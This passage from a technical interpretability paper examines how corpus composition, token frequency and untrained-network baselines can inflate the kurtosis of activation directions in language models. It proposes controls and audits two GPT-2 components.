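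Alashwali and Kent (2015), in *The use of a common location measure in the invariant coordinate selection*, derive an equivalent formula for finding clusters in data. Excess kurtosis changes sign when a domain makes up about 21% of the data, as it does for any on-off feature. This explains the rule of thumb in *Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* that maximising kurtosis finds outliers, while minimising it finds clusters of similar size. At the 21% share, a domain has no effect on excess kurtosis, however far its mean is from that of the rest of the data. *Projection Pursuit for non-Gaussian Independent Components* (2016) gives this as a reason to use skewness as well. In the example, skewness at that share is about 1.3, so it would reveal the domain.

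A shift of 10 standard deviations at every token of a domain is an idealisation. Individual tokens reach such values in Liu and Han's components, but a direction may respond to only some of a domain's tokens. In that case, $q$ is the share of positions where it responds.

### A domain with a different spread

A domain can also have the same mean and a larger variance. As with activation vectors of unequal length, the excess kurtosis is then $3\,\mathrm{Var}(W)/(\mathrm{mean}\,W)^2$, where $W$ is the variance at each position. This is a special case of a result by Javed (2026), in *The kurtosis of normal variance-mean mixtures*. For two domains, one with standard deviation 1 and the other with standard deviation $s$ and share $q$, it becomes

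$$\kappa = \frac{3\,q(1-q)(s^2-1)^2}{[1 + q(s^2-1)]^2}.$$

If 1% of positions have five times the usual standard deviation, the mean variance is 0.99 + 0.01 × 25 = 1.24 and the variance of $W$ is about 5.7. The excess kurtosis is 3 × 5.7/1.24², or about 11, even though the activations in each domain are exactly Gaussian. A difference in spread never makes the excess kurtosis negative.

The random-direction baseline is affected differently by these two kinds of domain. If the larger spread is equal in all directions, every direction, including the random ones, has an excess kurtosis of 11. Row normalisation largely removes this effect. A shift in the mean mainly affects the directions aligned with it. In 768 dimensions, a shift of 10 standard deviations typically moves the projection onto a random direction by only 0.36 standard deviations. The excess kurtosis of random directions therefore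 stays near zero, so the baseline looks Gaussian and the direction that separates the domains stands out.

Real domains may differ in both mean and standard deviation. A domain that makes up 1% of the corpus, with a mean shifted by 10 and five times the standard deviation of the rest, has an excess kurtosis of about 50 by Javed's general formula. This is more than the sum of the values for the shift alone (24) and the larger standard deviation alone (11).

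### Where unusual text comes from

General corpora such as the Pile combine many kinds of text. Code has long runs of spaces and brackets, tables repeat the same separators, and mathematical exercises follow fixed templates. Text in another language can differ from English at nearly every token. A tokenizer built mainly for English also splits foreign words into more pieces, so another language's share of token positions can be well above its share of words.

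Duplicated documents increase $q$ without adding any new kind of text. Suppose one document supplies 100 of a million positions, all shifted by 10 standard deviations along some direction. The excess kurtosis along that direction is about 1, and it rises to 8 if the corpus contains ten copies of the document. Boilerplate, such as licence notices, legal headers and website menus, has the same effect in documents that otherwise differ.

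Truncation changes which parts of documents appear in the dataset. Cutting every document after 1,024 tokens keeps all the titles and headers but discards most of the text in long documents. A feature that is on only for the first 20 tokens of each document has an excess kurtosis of about 46 if all documents are 1,024 tokens long, but 1.6 if they are cut to 128 tokens. This can happen even after removing the first token, which may have a massive activation. Liu and Han's audit includes two components of this kind, one for early positions in a document (excess kurtosis 11) and one for the start of an article after its title (12).

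A sample can contain many token positions but few documents of a particular type. A type that makes up 0.1% of the Pile should appear in about ten of the 10,000 documents in Pile-10k, the subset that Liu and Han used, but chance will usually put the number between 4 and 16. If the documents have similar lengths and the type's mean is shifted by 10 standard deviations, the excess kurtosis will range from about 4 to 12. The standard error for a million independent Gaussian values, 0.005, does not account for this variation.

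A single document can also raise the excess kurtosis. The dataset includes at most 1,024 tokens from each of 10,000 documents, so a full-length document supplies at least about 100 of the million sampled positions. If the activations at all of these positions are 20 standard deviations from the mean, the document alone gives an excess kurtosis of 15. At 30 standard deviations, it gives 68.

### Components tied to one kind of document

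Several components in the audit respond to a particular kind of document. The table gives each one's excess kurtosis and the average number of tokens, including the current token, needed to reproduce its activation. The last column gives a score out of 10 from a second expert, who tested the high-confidence labels on new prompts.

| Label | Model | Excess kurtosis | Tokens needed | Second expert's score |
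|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal document format | Qwen 3.5 2B | 56 | 1.9 | 8 |
| Study protocol | Qwen 3.5 2B | 46 | 3.5 | 10 |
| Citation in the Pandoc format | Qwen 3.5 2B | 29 | 4.9 | 9 |
| Turkish language | Gemma 2 2B | 28 | 1.2 | 10 |
| Object in a mechanical patent | Qwen 3.5 2B | 21 | 4.3 | 9 |
| JavaScript translation code | Qwen 3.5 2B | 17 | 8.0 | 7 |

The second expert wrote prompts that should activate each component and matched prompts that should not. The tests fully supported 121 of the 127 high-confidence labels and partially supported the other six. These components therefore respond to new text of the right kind and are unlikely to be artifacts of a single document. However, the expert saw the original label before choosing the prompts, which may have favoured confirmation.

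The kurtosis of these components still depends on the corpus. In a collection of Turkish newspapers, the Turkish component would be active almost everywhere and might have low kurtosis. In a corpus of court records, the same could happen to the component for legal formatting. The published tables do not show how many documents produce each component's large values, so we cannot tell how much the kurtosis would change in another sample of the Pile.

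This doubt applies more strongly to low-confidence labels. One GPT-2 component, with an excess kurtosis of 18, has a label about conditional repetition, and its strongest activation comes from what appears to be video game source code. A Gemma component labelled "71 in No." activates most strongly on a legal document about a government contract, yet its excess kurtosis is only 0.5. Unusual documents can therefore dominate the top examples even when the tails are not heavy.

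### One direction, several meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much the apparent meaning of a direction can depend on the corpus. They ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through BERT: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. For each direction, they looked at the ten sentences in each corpus with the largest projections onto it.

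Neuron 221 in the last layer seemed to represent song titles when tested on the Quora questions. In the question-answering passages, the sentences that activated it most began with dates and described historical events. In the novels, the sentences that activated it most described people taking objects out of pockets and bags. The annotated neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four corpora.

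The study also measured how often people find patterns in random directions, which Liu and Han's audit did not. Both annotators found a pattern for 27 of 33 random directions (82%) and 20 of 25 neurons (80%), but for only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences (14%). The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from but not how the researchers had selected them. A pattern in a direction's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the direction is special, at least in BERT.

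Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main reasons, apart from annotator error. First, the four corpora occupy different regions of the activation space, and a linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. Second, sentences that are close together in this space tend to be similar in meaning. The sentences at the far end of any direction are often neighbours, so they share a pattern, but which sentences are at that end depends on the corpus.

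The experiment used one vector per sentence and did not measure kurtosis. It supports the assumption that domains have different means, but does not establish how large the shift is. Some directions had a more consistent meaning: certain words became steadily more or less common along them in more than one corpus.

### Secondary peaks in the distribution of activations

Mixtures also appear in the overall distribution of activation values. The evidence comes from an analysis of three GPT-2 and three Pythia models on 24,000 short sentences that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote, 200 for each combination of ten subjects and twelve styles or languages. For each combination and layer, the analysis pooled all residual stream values and fitted several standard distributions to them.

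In the Pythia models, the logistic distribution and its relatives fitted best 85% of the time. A logistic distribution has an excess kurtosis of 1.2. In the GPT-2 models, a $t$-distribution with much heavier tails fitted best 37% of the time. Small secondary peaks, or minor modes, appeared on both sides of the main peak and were clearest for Japanese sentences.

A follow-up used these distributions to predict a text's subject and style, training on 80% of the sentences and testing on the rest. Prediction worked very well for Japanese and fairly well for Spanish and for text in capital letters. For many subjects, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.2 to 0.35. Using only values from the minor modes in the tails raised the average F1 score in four of the models, by 0.03 for subjects and 0.06 for styles, but failed almost completely in the two smaller Pythia models.

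These results link the tails to properties of the text, but they do not establish that any direction is heavy-tailed. Pooling has the same weakness as coordinate kurtosis, because one coordinate that always lies far from zero can produce a minor mode without being heavy-tailed. Japanese and capitalised text also use different tokens from ordinary English, so token identity could explain much of the predictive success. Repeating the analysis on natural text, one direction at a time, would address the pooling problem, but accounting for token identity would also require a lookup baseline.

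### Very rare latents without a clear meaning

Sparse autoencoders can also produce latents that are active extremely rarely. In a 2023 replication of Bricken and colleagues' experiment on a one-layer language model, about 60% of the latents were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. These latents seemed uninterpretable on informal inspection, and removing them lowered a measure of reconstruction quality only from 92% to 91%.

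By the on-off formula, these latents have an excess kurtosis of roughly 10,000 or more without any known meaning.

These latents also pointed in nearly the same direction. Of their encoder vectors, 97.5% had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average, and one data point activated 95% of the latents at once. Treating them as separate discoveries would mean counting nearly the same direction many times. An SAE trained from a different random seed found almost the same average direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.96. Agreement between seeds does not show that a direction is meaningful, because both SAEs share the same network, text and training method.

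The cause is unclear, but one suggestion is that these latents were becoming permanently inactive. Their directions need not be heavy-tailed. A Gaussian projection exceeds 3.7 standard deviations at about one position in 10,000, so a latent with its threshold there would fire just as rarely. Computing the kurtosis of the projection before the threshold is applied would distinguish a heavy-tailed direction from a Gaussian one with a high threshold.

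### Controls for the composition of the dataset

The controls below keep the network and the direction fixed and change the text.

1. **Remove duplicates.** Compare documents by their overlapping word sequences to find near-copies as well as exact ones, and look for repeated passages within different documents. Do this before any other control. In the example with ten copies of one document, deleting a single copy lowers the excess kurtosis only from 8.2 to 7.5, while removing all the duplicates lowers it to 1.

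2. **Count the documents behind the tail.** For each document, add up the fourth powers of its deviations from the overall mean and divide by the total for the corpus. If $c_D$ is the share of document $D$, then $1/\sum_D c_D^2$ is the effective number of documents. For the document at 30 standard deviations, the share is about 96% and the effective number is close to 1. When reading top examples, show at most one per document.

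3. **Delete one document or domain at a time.** For each document, store the number of positions and the sums of $z$, $z^2$, $z^3$ and $z^4$. After subtracting one document's sums from the totals and dividing by the remaining number of positions, the averages $m_1$ to $m_4$ give

$$\kappa = \frac{m_4 - 4m_1m_3 + 6m_1^2m_2 - 3m_1^4}{(m_2 - m_1^2)^2} - 3.$$

This gives every leave-one-out value without running the network again. Researchers should report the lowest value and the document whose removal produces it. They should then repeat the search without that document, because the direction may have been fitted to it.

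4. **Compute kurtosis within domains.** Do this separately for code, prose, each language and so on. It also helps to subtract each domain's mean from its projections and recompute the pooled kurtosis. If the value collapses, differences in the mean produced it. If it falls only after dividing by each domain's standard deviation as well, differences in spread contributed.

5. **Reweight the domains.** Average the stored moments of each domain with new weights and apply the same formula. Equal weights are a natural alternative to the corpus's own proportions, but no set of weights is correct for every purpose. A range of values over several plausible mixtures is more informative than one number.

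6. **Repeat the analysis on a second corpus.** Keep the direction fixed, recompute its kurtosis, and read the new top examples. Then run a fresh search on the second corpus and check whether it finds a similar direction.

Published work usually applies weaker versions of these checks. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) counts how many of the Pile's component datasets contribute to each set of top-activating prompts, and finds at least two in every case. No set therefore depends entirely on one source, but a set with 19 prompts from code and one from an encyclopaedia would pass this check. The effective number of documents would detect such an imbalance.

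Results will probably differ on a second corpus. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested SAE features for Gemma 2 on whether the model can recognise answerable questions, and found that the features transferred inconsistently between datasets. The network may represent answerability differently in each dataset, or the SAEs may split one general feature into several narrow ones.

### Rare features that are real

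These controls can also lead an analyst to reject a genuine feature. Suppose code makes up 1% of a corpus, and a feature is on at half of the code tokens and nowhere else. It is then on at 0.5% of positions in the whole corpus, where its excess kurtosis is 195. Within code, its excess kurtosis is −2. In all other text, the feature never varies, so its kurtosis is undefined. An analyst who looked only within domains would find no heavy tail, even though the feature may be important for processing code.

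Measuring kurtosis within each domain hides a feature for the domain itself even more completely. A direction that only separates Turkish from other languages has constant activation within each group, apart from noise. Low kurtosis within domains shows that the heavy tail comes from differences between them. The network may still have learned those differences, since identifying the language helps a language model predict text. An untrained network may also separate languages through their tokens, so it is still needed as a comparison.

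Leave-one-document-out tests have a similar limit. If only one document in the sample contains chess notation, deleting it removes all the evidence for a chess feature. The sample is then too small to support a conclusion, and researchers need to collect more chess documents.

Some features may be too rare for a general corpus to reveal. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* studied Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat's refusal direction, which affects whether the model declines a request. SAEs trained on the Pile failed to reconstruct this direction from a few interpretable latents. SAEs trained on chat data did much better and found more useful latents for steering refusals. The results are preliminary and concern one small model, but they show that a direction can matter to a model's behaviour and still be hard to find in ordinary web text.

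When the suspected context is rare, the analyst can write new examples of it. Liu and Han did this for a GPT-2 component labelled "Gaming language", which has an excess kurtosis of 31. A new sentence of advice about fighting a dragon in a game scored 21.5, while a sentence with similar grammar about leaving before dinner scored 0.2. This test does not depend on how much gaming text the original corpus contained.

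## Testing whether a direction depends on learned computation

A direction that keeps its high kurtosis on new documents, with the outliers removed, may still detect only a single word. It may also respond to context in a way that an untrained network would too. To show that the direction depends on learned computation, an analyst needs separate evidence about the current token, the context, the effect of training and the network's predictions.

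### Subtracting the mean for each token

Let $\mu_t$ be the mean projection over all positions that hold token $t$, and $\sigma_t^2$ the variance over those positions. Each projection is then the sum of a token part, $\mu_t$, and a remainder, $r$. A lookup table could supply the token part, whereas the remainder changes with the context. Their variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(z) = \mathrm{Var}(\mu_t) + \mathrm{mean}(\sigma_t^2),$$

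where frequent tokens count in proportion to their frequency.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) applies a similar split to whole activation vectors. Late in the context, the current token and the task together account for most of the variance. But a part's share of the variance can be a misleading guide to its share of the kurtosis. Suppose one token fills 0.1% of positions and always contributes 20 to the activation, while context adds standard Gaussian noise everywhere. The token part supplies only 29% of the variance but all of the excess kurtosis of 81. The analyst therefore has to compute the kurtosis of each part.

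The remainder has an excess kurtosis of

$$\kappa(r) = \frac{\mathrm{mean}(\sigma_t^4 \kappa_t) + 3\,\mathrm{Var}(\sigma_t^2)}{(\mathrm{mean}\,\sigma_t^2)^2},$$

where $\kappa_t$ is the excess kurtosis within token $t$. The term $3\,\mathrm{Var}(\sigma_t^2)$ is the effect of unequal spread described earlier for domains, here applied to tokens. Tokens are likely to differ in spread in any network, because some occur in more varied contexts than others. A heavy-tailed remainder is therefore not enough to establish a context feature.

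Dividing each remainder by its token's standard deviation removes this effect. The next table compares four cases, all with standard Gaussian noise and unlimited data. The last three columns give excess kurtosis.

| Source of the tail | Variance from token means | Whole projection | Remainder | Remainder after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token (0.1% of positions) with a value of 20 | 29% | 81 | 0 | 0 |
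| Context feature (0.1% of positions, any token) with a value of 20 | 0% | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| One token (0.1% of positions) with ten times the usual spread | 0% | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| One token (1% of positions) with a value of 20 in a tenth of its contexts | 3% | 81 | 57 | 0.05 |

The last row could describe a direction for one sense of an ambiguous word. Division almost eliminates the direction's kurtosis because the pooled value averages over all tokens, and the word's token fills only 1% of positions. Within that token, the excess kurtosis is still 4.8, so analysts should also list the individual tokens with the highest kurtosis.

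Rare tokens make the split unreliable. If a token occurs once, its mean equals its only value and the remainder is zero. In a sample with a million positions and 47,000 distinct tokens, token means would appear to explain about 5% of the variance of pure noise. Estimating the means on other documents avoids this bias, but the estimates are still noisy for tokens that occur only a few times. The sample-size ceiling described earlier also applies to kurtosis within a token, so a token that occurs 20 times cannot have an excess kurtosis above about 15.

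Subtracting the input embedding does not remove all of the current token's contribution to the residual stream. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) splits GPT-2 Medium's residual stream into the token embedding and everything the layers add. The embedding has a constant length of about 3.1, while the added part grows from 6.3 to 9.7 and points partly against the embedding (cosine similarity about −0.35). The paper calls the added part contextual, but it also includes whatever the layers compute from the current token alone. Computing token means separately in each layer assigns that contribution to the token part.

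### Shortening the context

The effective receptive field (ERF) measures how many tokens are needed to reproduce a component's activation. Liu and Han compute it as follows:

1. Find the position where the component's score is largest in absolute value, and record the sign.
2. Collect the positions where the score has the same sign and is more than half as large. This usually gives about 20 examples.
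3. For each example, run the model on the target token alone, then on the last two tokens, and so on up to 11.
4. Stop at the first length where the component has its original sign and is among the 15 largest scores in absolute value. If no length succeeds, record 11.
5. Average the lengths over the examples.

Early layers contain mostly components with a short ERF, and late layers also contain many of them. Components that need the most context are often most common in the middle layers.

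Because ERF and excess kurtosis have a negative rank correlation (−0.41 to −0.50, as mentioned earlier), an analyst who inspects only the components with the highest kurtosis tends to select local directions. If the ranks follow the pattern of a bivariate normal distribution, about 80% of the top tenth by kurtosis have a below-median ERF.

Many of these local directions are lexical. Besides the 54 word components in the audit, annotators classed 33 as responding to short phrases and 11 to surface forms such as capital letters. These three groups make up 69% of the 143 components that received a type. Of the rest, 20 respond to sentence structure or topic, and 25 to genre, position, distant words or more complex conditions. The audit sampled components at random, so a list ranked by kurtosis would probably contain a larger share of lexical components.

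Liu and Han suggest that locality may explain why kurtosis correlates with interpretability scores. When a single word triggers a component, the pattern is obvious from its top examples. A component that depends on a distant sentence is harder to label, even if it is just as consistent. They describe this as a correlation only, and there are exceptions, such as a GPT-2 component for repeated section headers that has an excess kurtosis of 23 and an ERF of 7.7.

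The recovery rule in step 4 is lenient because it uses the component's rank and ignores how much of the original score remains. For example, a GPT-2 component for citations scored −9.5 and −16.0 on two real citations. It scored −2.1 on a counterexample, an ordinary sentence that mentions "Smith and Lee (2021)", but still ranked 14th, which the ERF rule would count as a recovery. A stricter rule would also require the shortened text to produce most of the original score.

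Deleting earlier tokens also moves the target closer to the start of the text. A component that responds to early positions could then have an ERF of 1 without responding to any particular word. The massive activation of the first token may also hide the component under study. Replacing the earlier text with unrelated text of the same length avoids both problems.

The opposite test keeps the token and changes its context. Liu and Han used a paragraph in which "bank" appears four times, twice meaning a financial bank and twice a riverbank. At GPT-2's embedding layer, all four have identical components. By layer 10, the first riverbank has components for sitting, body movement and outdoor areas, while the financial banks have components for investment and departments. The second riverbank still has financial components because the words "of earth" come after it, and the model processes text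 from left to right.

This test is more convincing than following one component through a sentence. Liu and Han also show a layer-6 component that is active on "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", and they interpret it as tracking a financial context. But each of those words is financial on its own, so a trained lookup table could produce much the same pattern.

### Tokenized autoencoders

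Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, build the token part into the autoencoder. The encoder is unchanged, but the reconstruction of an activation $a$ at token $t$ includes a vector for that token:

$$\hat a = W_{\mathrm{dec}} f(a) + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + W_{\mathrm{lookup}}(t).$$

Here $f(a)$ contains the latent activations. Training starts each token's vector at the activation the token produces alone after a start-of-text marker, then adjusts it. The latents no longer have to reconstruct the part of the activation that is predictable from the token alone, so more of them are available to represent context.

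Dooms and Wilhelm ran each vocabulary token through GPT-2 Small on its own to find latents that respond to single tokens. Single tokens activated 76% of the latents in a widely used public SAE for layer 8. In their tokenized SAEs for the same layer, the share was below 5%.

The 76% figure is too high an estimate of how many latents are only token detectors. For 39% of these latents, or about 30% of the total, the best token from the isolated test matched the latent's strongest activation in longer text. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35–45% of all latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. Pairs matter because subtracting token means leaves the previous word's influence in the remainder, so a heavy-tailed remainder may reflect a two-word phrase.

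Other definitions give very different counts. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, examined the same family of GPT-2 SAEs. For a latent to qualify, one whole word and its variants had to fill at least 60% of its top 20 activations, and its strongest activation had to be well above the next. Only 364 latents qualified, 331 of them in layer 0 and one in layer 8. That is 0.12% of the latents across all 12 layers. The paper reports 1.48% because it divides the 12-layer total by the number of latents in one layer. Without the whole-word rule, the count rises to 4,227.

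The number of token types a latent responds to also varies with the layer. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) reports that 45.7% of layer-0 latents in a model of medical records respond to one token type, while the average latent at layer 6 responds to about 30. A published share of single-token latents is therefore hard to interpret without the layer and the definition of "single-token" used.

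For a kurtosis analysis, the equivalent step is to subtract each token's mean vector from the activations and repeat the search. Running text gives better estimates of these vectors than isolated tokens do. In the online discussion of *Tokenized SAEs*, the trained token vectors identified the last token of a passage with 88–98% accuracy, depending on the layer, compared with 35–77% for activations from isolated tokens.

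Removing the token part can also weaken a real feature. In early experiments, Dooms and Wilhelm removed single-token directions from the encoder's input. A "Golden Gate Bridge" latent normally responds to each of the three words in the right context, but such latents tended not to activate after this removal. Analysts should therefore compare the searches before and after subtraction rather than discard everything that disappears.

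### Following a direction through training

Checkpoints from different stages of training show when a direction appears. Tracing a direction from the final model back through earlier checkpoints requires matching activation patterns rather than reusing the direction itself, because the network may have represented the same property along a different direction earlier in training.

*How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) trains a separate SAE at each of six checkpoints, from step 10 to step 988,240, so latent 9 at one checkpoint has no built-in connection to latent 9 at the next. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) links latents from consecutive checkpoints by correlating their activations on the same samples. It then uses an assignment algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total correlation.

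This matching can make unlearned directions look like stable features. A detector for "after" in the untrained network correlates strongly with one in the final network because both respond to the same positions. This correlation is evidence only that both networks distinguish the word. The paper also counts a latent as alive only if it is active on at least 0.5% of samples. If each sample is a single position, this excludes on-off features with an excess kurtosis above 195.

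*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) finds that in Pythia-410M, activations for token-level features often form partial clusters before training begins, while those for concept-level features start out scattered and gradually come together. This is what we would expect if the untrained network acted as a random lookup table. The paper's two-dimensional plots are only illustrative, but it also measures the gradual change numerically.

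To test a direction, an analyst can mark the positions where it is most active in the final model. The analyst then trains a linear classifier at each checkpoint to identify those positions from the activations, and tests it on held-out documents. If the classifier does as well at step 0 as at the final checkpoint, the information was available before training. If accuracy rises during training, learning made the information easier to read. Running the same test on a lookup table shows how much of the accuracy comes from token identity.

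Massive activations and outlier dimensions also emerge during training, so the analyst should exclude them before running the comparison.

### Intervening on a direction

An intervention changes the activation along a direction to test how this affects the network's output. Cho and colleagues did this for single-token latents in five of the six language models they studied at full depth, and for one layer of GPT-2 Small. They selected latents whose decoder directions aligned closely with one token's embedding. Wherever such a latent was active, they subtracted its contribution from the residual stream and measured the change in the token's logit, the score from which the model calculates that token's probability. For comparison, they removed the contributions of random latents that came from the same SAE and had similar activation strength.

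In a test on 4,096 passages of 128 tokens, removing single-token latents lowered the logit significantly more than removing the controls in 178 of 208 layers, after correction for the number of tests.

| Model and SAE family | Significant layers | Median change in logit | Token keeps a similar rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.002 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.005 | 68% |
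| Gemma 2 9B, GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.006 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B, GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.003 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.027 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.374 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.003 | 96% |

The last column gives the share of latents whose removal leaves the token's rank at no more than twice its original value, when the rank is read out at the same layer.

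Most median effects are tiny. A change of −0.002 lowers a token's odds by about 0.2%, compared with 31% for the Llama median. Average effects are larger, especially in late layers. In Gemma 2 2B with GemmaScope, the average change is −0.02 in the first quarter of layers and −0.26 in the last quarter. Removals in early layers affect the layers that follow more than removals in late layers do.

When a latent is active on "after", the network is predicting the next word, so the logit for "after" measures how strongly the network predicts that the word will repeat. In late layers, a direction close to a token's embedding may also represent a prediction of that token rather than its presence in the input. Either effect would be causal, but neither would show that the network uses the latent to interpret the word it has just read.

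The alignment itself could also lower the logit. GPT-2 and Gemma use the same matrix for input embeddings and output logits, so removing a vector that points along a token's embedding directly reduces that token's logit. Cho and colleagues therefore added controls with similar alignment. The single-token latents still had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine tests, but few controls matched them closely. In layer 1 of Llama, the controls lowered the logit by 1.3 on average and the single-token latents by 1.9, although the controls were much less aligned.

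The same direct effect would occur in an untrained network with a shared embedding and unembedding matrix. GPT-2's initial weights give each embedding a length of about 0.55. If a token's embedding makes up 1% of the squared length of the final residual stream, roughly the share Zhou and Bordelon found at initialisation, it adds about $\sqrt{768} \times 0.1 \times 0.55 \approx 1.5$ to the token's own logit. Removing the embedding removes that contribution, so a causal effect on the same token's logit is not evidence of learning.

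The size of the effect also depends on the autoencoder, so it is not a property of the network alone. In layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, Cho and colleagues compared TopK SAEs of equal width that differed in how many latents could be active at once. Removing a single-token latent lowered the logit by an average of 0.152 with 25 active latents and 0.036 with 100.

A better test for contextual information leaves the token part in place. If $v$ is the direction and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations, the analyst replaces each activation $h$ with

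$$h' = h - (z - \mu_t)\,\frac{\Sigma v}{v^{\top}\Sigma v}.$$

This edit sets the projection onto $v$ to the token's mean and leaves every projection uncorrelated with it unchanged. Subtracting a multiple of $v$ itself would usually change some of those other projections. The analyst then measures how much worse the network predicts the actual next token on held-out text, and compares this with the effect of similar-sized changes along other directions.

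In an intervention test, Liu and Han removed components associated with a news category and measured how classifiers trained on the activations responded. Removing a small or moderate number of ICA components affected the target category more selectively than removing public SAE latents. This shows that the components separate the categories well, but not that the language model relies on them for its predictions.

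### Token-local and unlearned directions

A direction that responds only to the current token can still depend on training. Trained embeddings place related tokens close together. According to the discussion of *Tokenized SAEs*, GPT-2's vectors for close variants such as "cat" and "Cat" generally have a cosine similarity between 0.5 and 0.8, while random vectors of the same dimension typically have a similarity of about 0.04. A direction that responds to "solved", "addressed" and "resolved" therefore reflects learning, even though a trained lookup table could reproduce it. A direction that responds only to "after" is not evidence of learning, because a random table also has a direction that isolates that token.

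A direction can also depend on context without any learning. For example, an untrained attention head might average evenly over the last 100 tokens, each with a random 768-dimensional vector. If ten of those tokens are closing brackets, the average projection onto the bracket's direction is about 2.8. If tokens were independent, ordinary variation between contexts would be only about 0.1. This direction in the head's output therefore detects code with many brackets, and it would have a long ERF and a heavy-tailed remainder.

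The table lists the evidence for each claim.

| Claim | Results that support it in combination |
|---|---|
| The direction detects one token | Token means account for the kurtosis; the response survives a change of context but not a change of token |
| Training shaped the network's representation of tokens | The direction responds to a group of related tokens; random tables and untrained networks produce no comparable groups |
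| The direction depends on context | The same token has clearly different values in different contexts; the heavy tail does not come only from differences in spread between tokens |
| Training created this dependence on context | The direction depends on context; classifiers on step-0 and re-randomised networks identify the same positions much less accurately |
| The network uses the contextual information | The direction depends on context; replacing the remainder with zero harms predictions more than comparable changes do |

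The comparison has to test the trained and untrained networks for the same property of the text. An untrained network may contain a context-dependent direction, such as the bracket detector, with equally high kurtosis and still be unable to distinguish a riverbank from a financial bank. A trained network may also represent that distinction clearly along a direction with low kurtosis.

Removing a learned direction may barely change the model's predictions, because other directions can carry the same information. A removal that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that training did not create the direction. To check for redundancy, the analyst can test whether a classifier still recovers the property after the removal and, if it does, remove the other directions that carry it.

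## Combining the controls in one audit

Each control rules out one explanation for a heavy tail, so an analyst has to apply several to the same component before drawing a conclusion. In Liu and Han's audit, the GPT-2 Small component L0/C192 (component 192 in layer 0) responds to the word "after" and has an excess kurtosis of 298, the highest among the 50 GPT-2 components audited. L8/C738 responds when a text repeats the form of an earlier section header, and its excess kurtosis is 23, close to the median of those 50. Ranking by kurtosis would put the "after" component first, but the header component is the better candidate for learned use of context.

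### The "after" component

Both components have far higher kurtosis than random directions. Their kurtosis is also far above 0.6, the approximate excess kurtosis along a direction fitted to one of a million noise vectors in GPT-2 Small. The next question is how much of it token frequency could produce.

A direction that is 1 on a single token and 0 on all others has an excess kurtosis of 298, by the on-off formula, if the token fills one position in 303. UCREL's *Frequency lists* for the British National Corpus show that "after" is less common, with 927 uses as a preposition per million words, or one in 1,079. At that frequency, a perfect detector of the preposition would have an excess kurtosis of about 1,070.

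The component is therefore less selective than a perfect detector. Its kurtosis is consistent with a Gaussian background plus a spike that supplies 53% of the variance, because 0.53² × 1,070 is about 300. In the test sentences, a spike 22.6 standard deviations high at 0.0927% of positions would supply a similar share, 47%.

The true share of positions occupied by "after" is uncertain. UCREL's figure excludes its use as a conjunction, but the component responded about equally to both uses in a test with one sentence for each. GPT-2's tokens also include punctuation marks and word fragments, which lowers any word's share of positions, and the Pile contains different text from the British corpus.

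The conclusion holds across a range of token frequencies. By the earlier formula for a whitened random table with 768 dimensions, any token that fills between about 0.03% and 0.17% of positions has a direction with an excess kurtosis of at least 298. The current token alone is enough to reproduce the component's activation (an ERF of 1.0), so these results can be explained without learning.

### The repeated-header component

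A random lookup table could also produce an excess kurtosis of 23, so the evidence for the header component has to come from what it responds to. Reproducing its activation takes 7.7 tokens on average. In one test prompt, it scored −11.2 on the "2" of "Section 2", which followed an earlier "Section 1" header. In another, it scored −7.5 on the second "Cat" in a text that labels its parts "Cat:", "Dog:" and "Cat:". A lookup table would give "Cat" the same value both times.

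Its lower kurtosis does not necessarily mean that it is active more often. If all its responses were 11.2 standard deviations high, they would have to occur at about 0.15% of positions to give an excess kurtosis of 23, which is close to the estimated frequency of "after". These responses would supply only about 19% of the variance, so most of the difference in kurtosis would come from their height.

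An untrained attention head that averages over the context can detect that a text contains many colons. Detecting a repeated label is harder, because the same direction has to respond to any repeated label, whether "Cat" or another. Random query and key weights do not systematically make a token attend to earlier copies of itself, so an untrained network has no obvious way to detect the repetition, although only an experiment can confirm this.

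The published evidence is still limited. Because failed examples count as 11 tokens, an average of 7.7 could mean that a third of the examples need only the current token and the rest fail at every length. The annotators had only medium confidence in the label, and the second expert checked high-confidence labels, so did not check this one.

A more specific test would change only the first "Cat" to "Bird", so that the label no longer repeats but the colons and the final token stay the same. If the score drops sharply across many such pairs, the component responds to repetition. If it stays high, the component may be detecting text with many headers.

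The next table lists the state of each check.

| Check | "After" component | Header component | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Far above | Far above | Published |
| ICA on Gaussian noise; held-out documents | Likely to pass | Likely to pass | Not yet run |
| Random token table | No higher than the table | Within the table's range | Calculated, not yet run |
| First tokens removed | Unknown | Unknown | Not yet run |
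| Number of documents behind the tail | Probably many | Unknown | Not yet counted |
| Tokens needed (ERF) | 1.0 | 7.7 | Published |
| New prompts | Follows the word | Responds to different repeated labels | Published |
| Second expert | 10 out of 10 | Not included | Published for "after" only |
| Untrained networks | Counterpart likely | Unknown | Not yet run |
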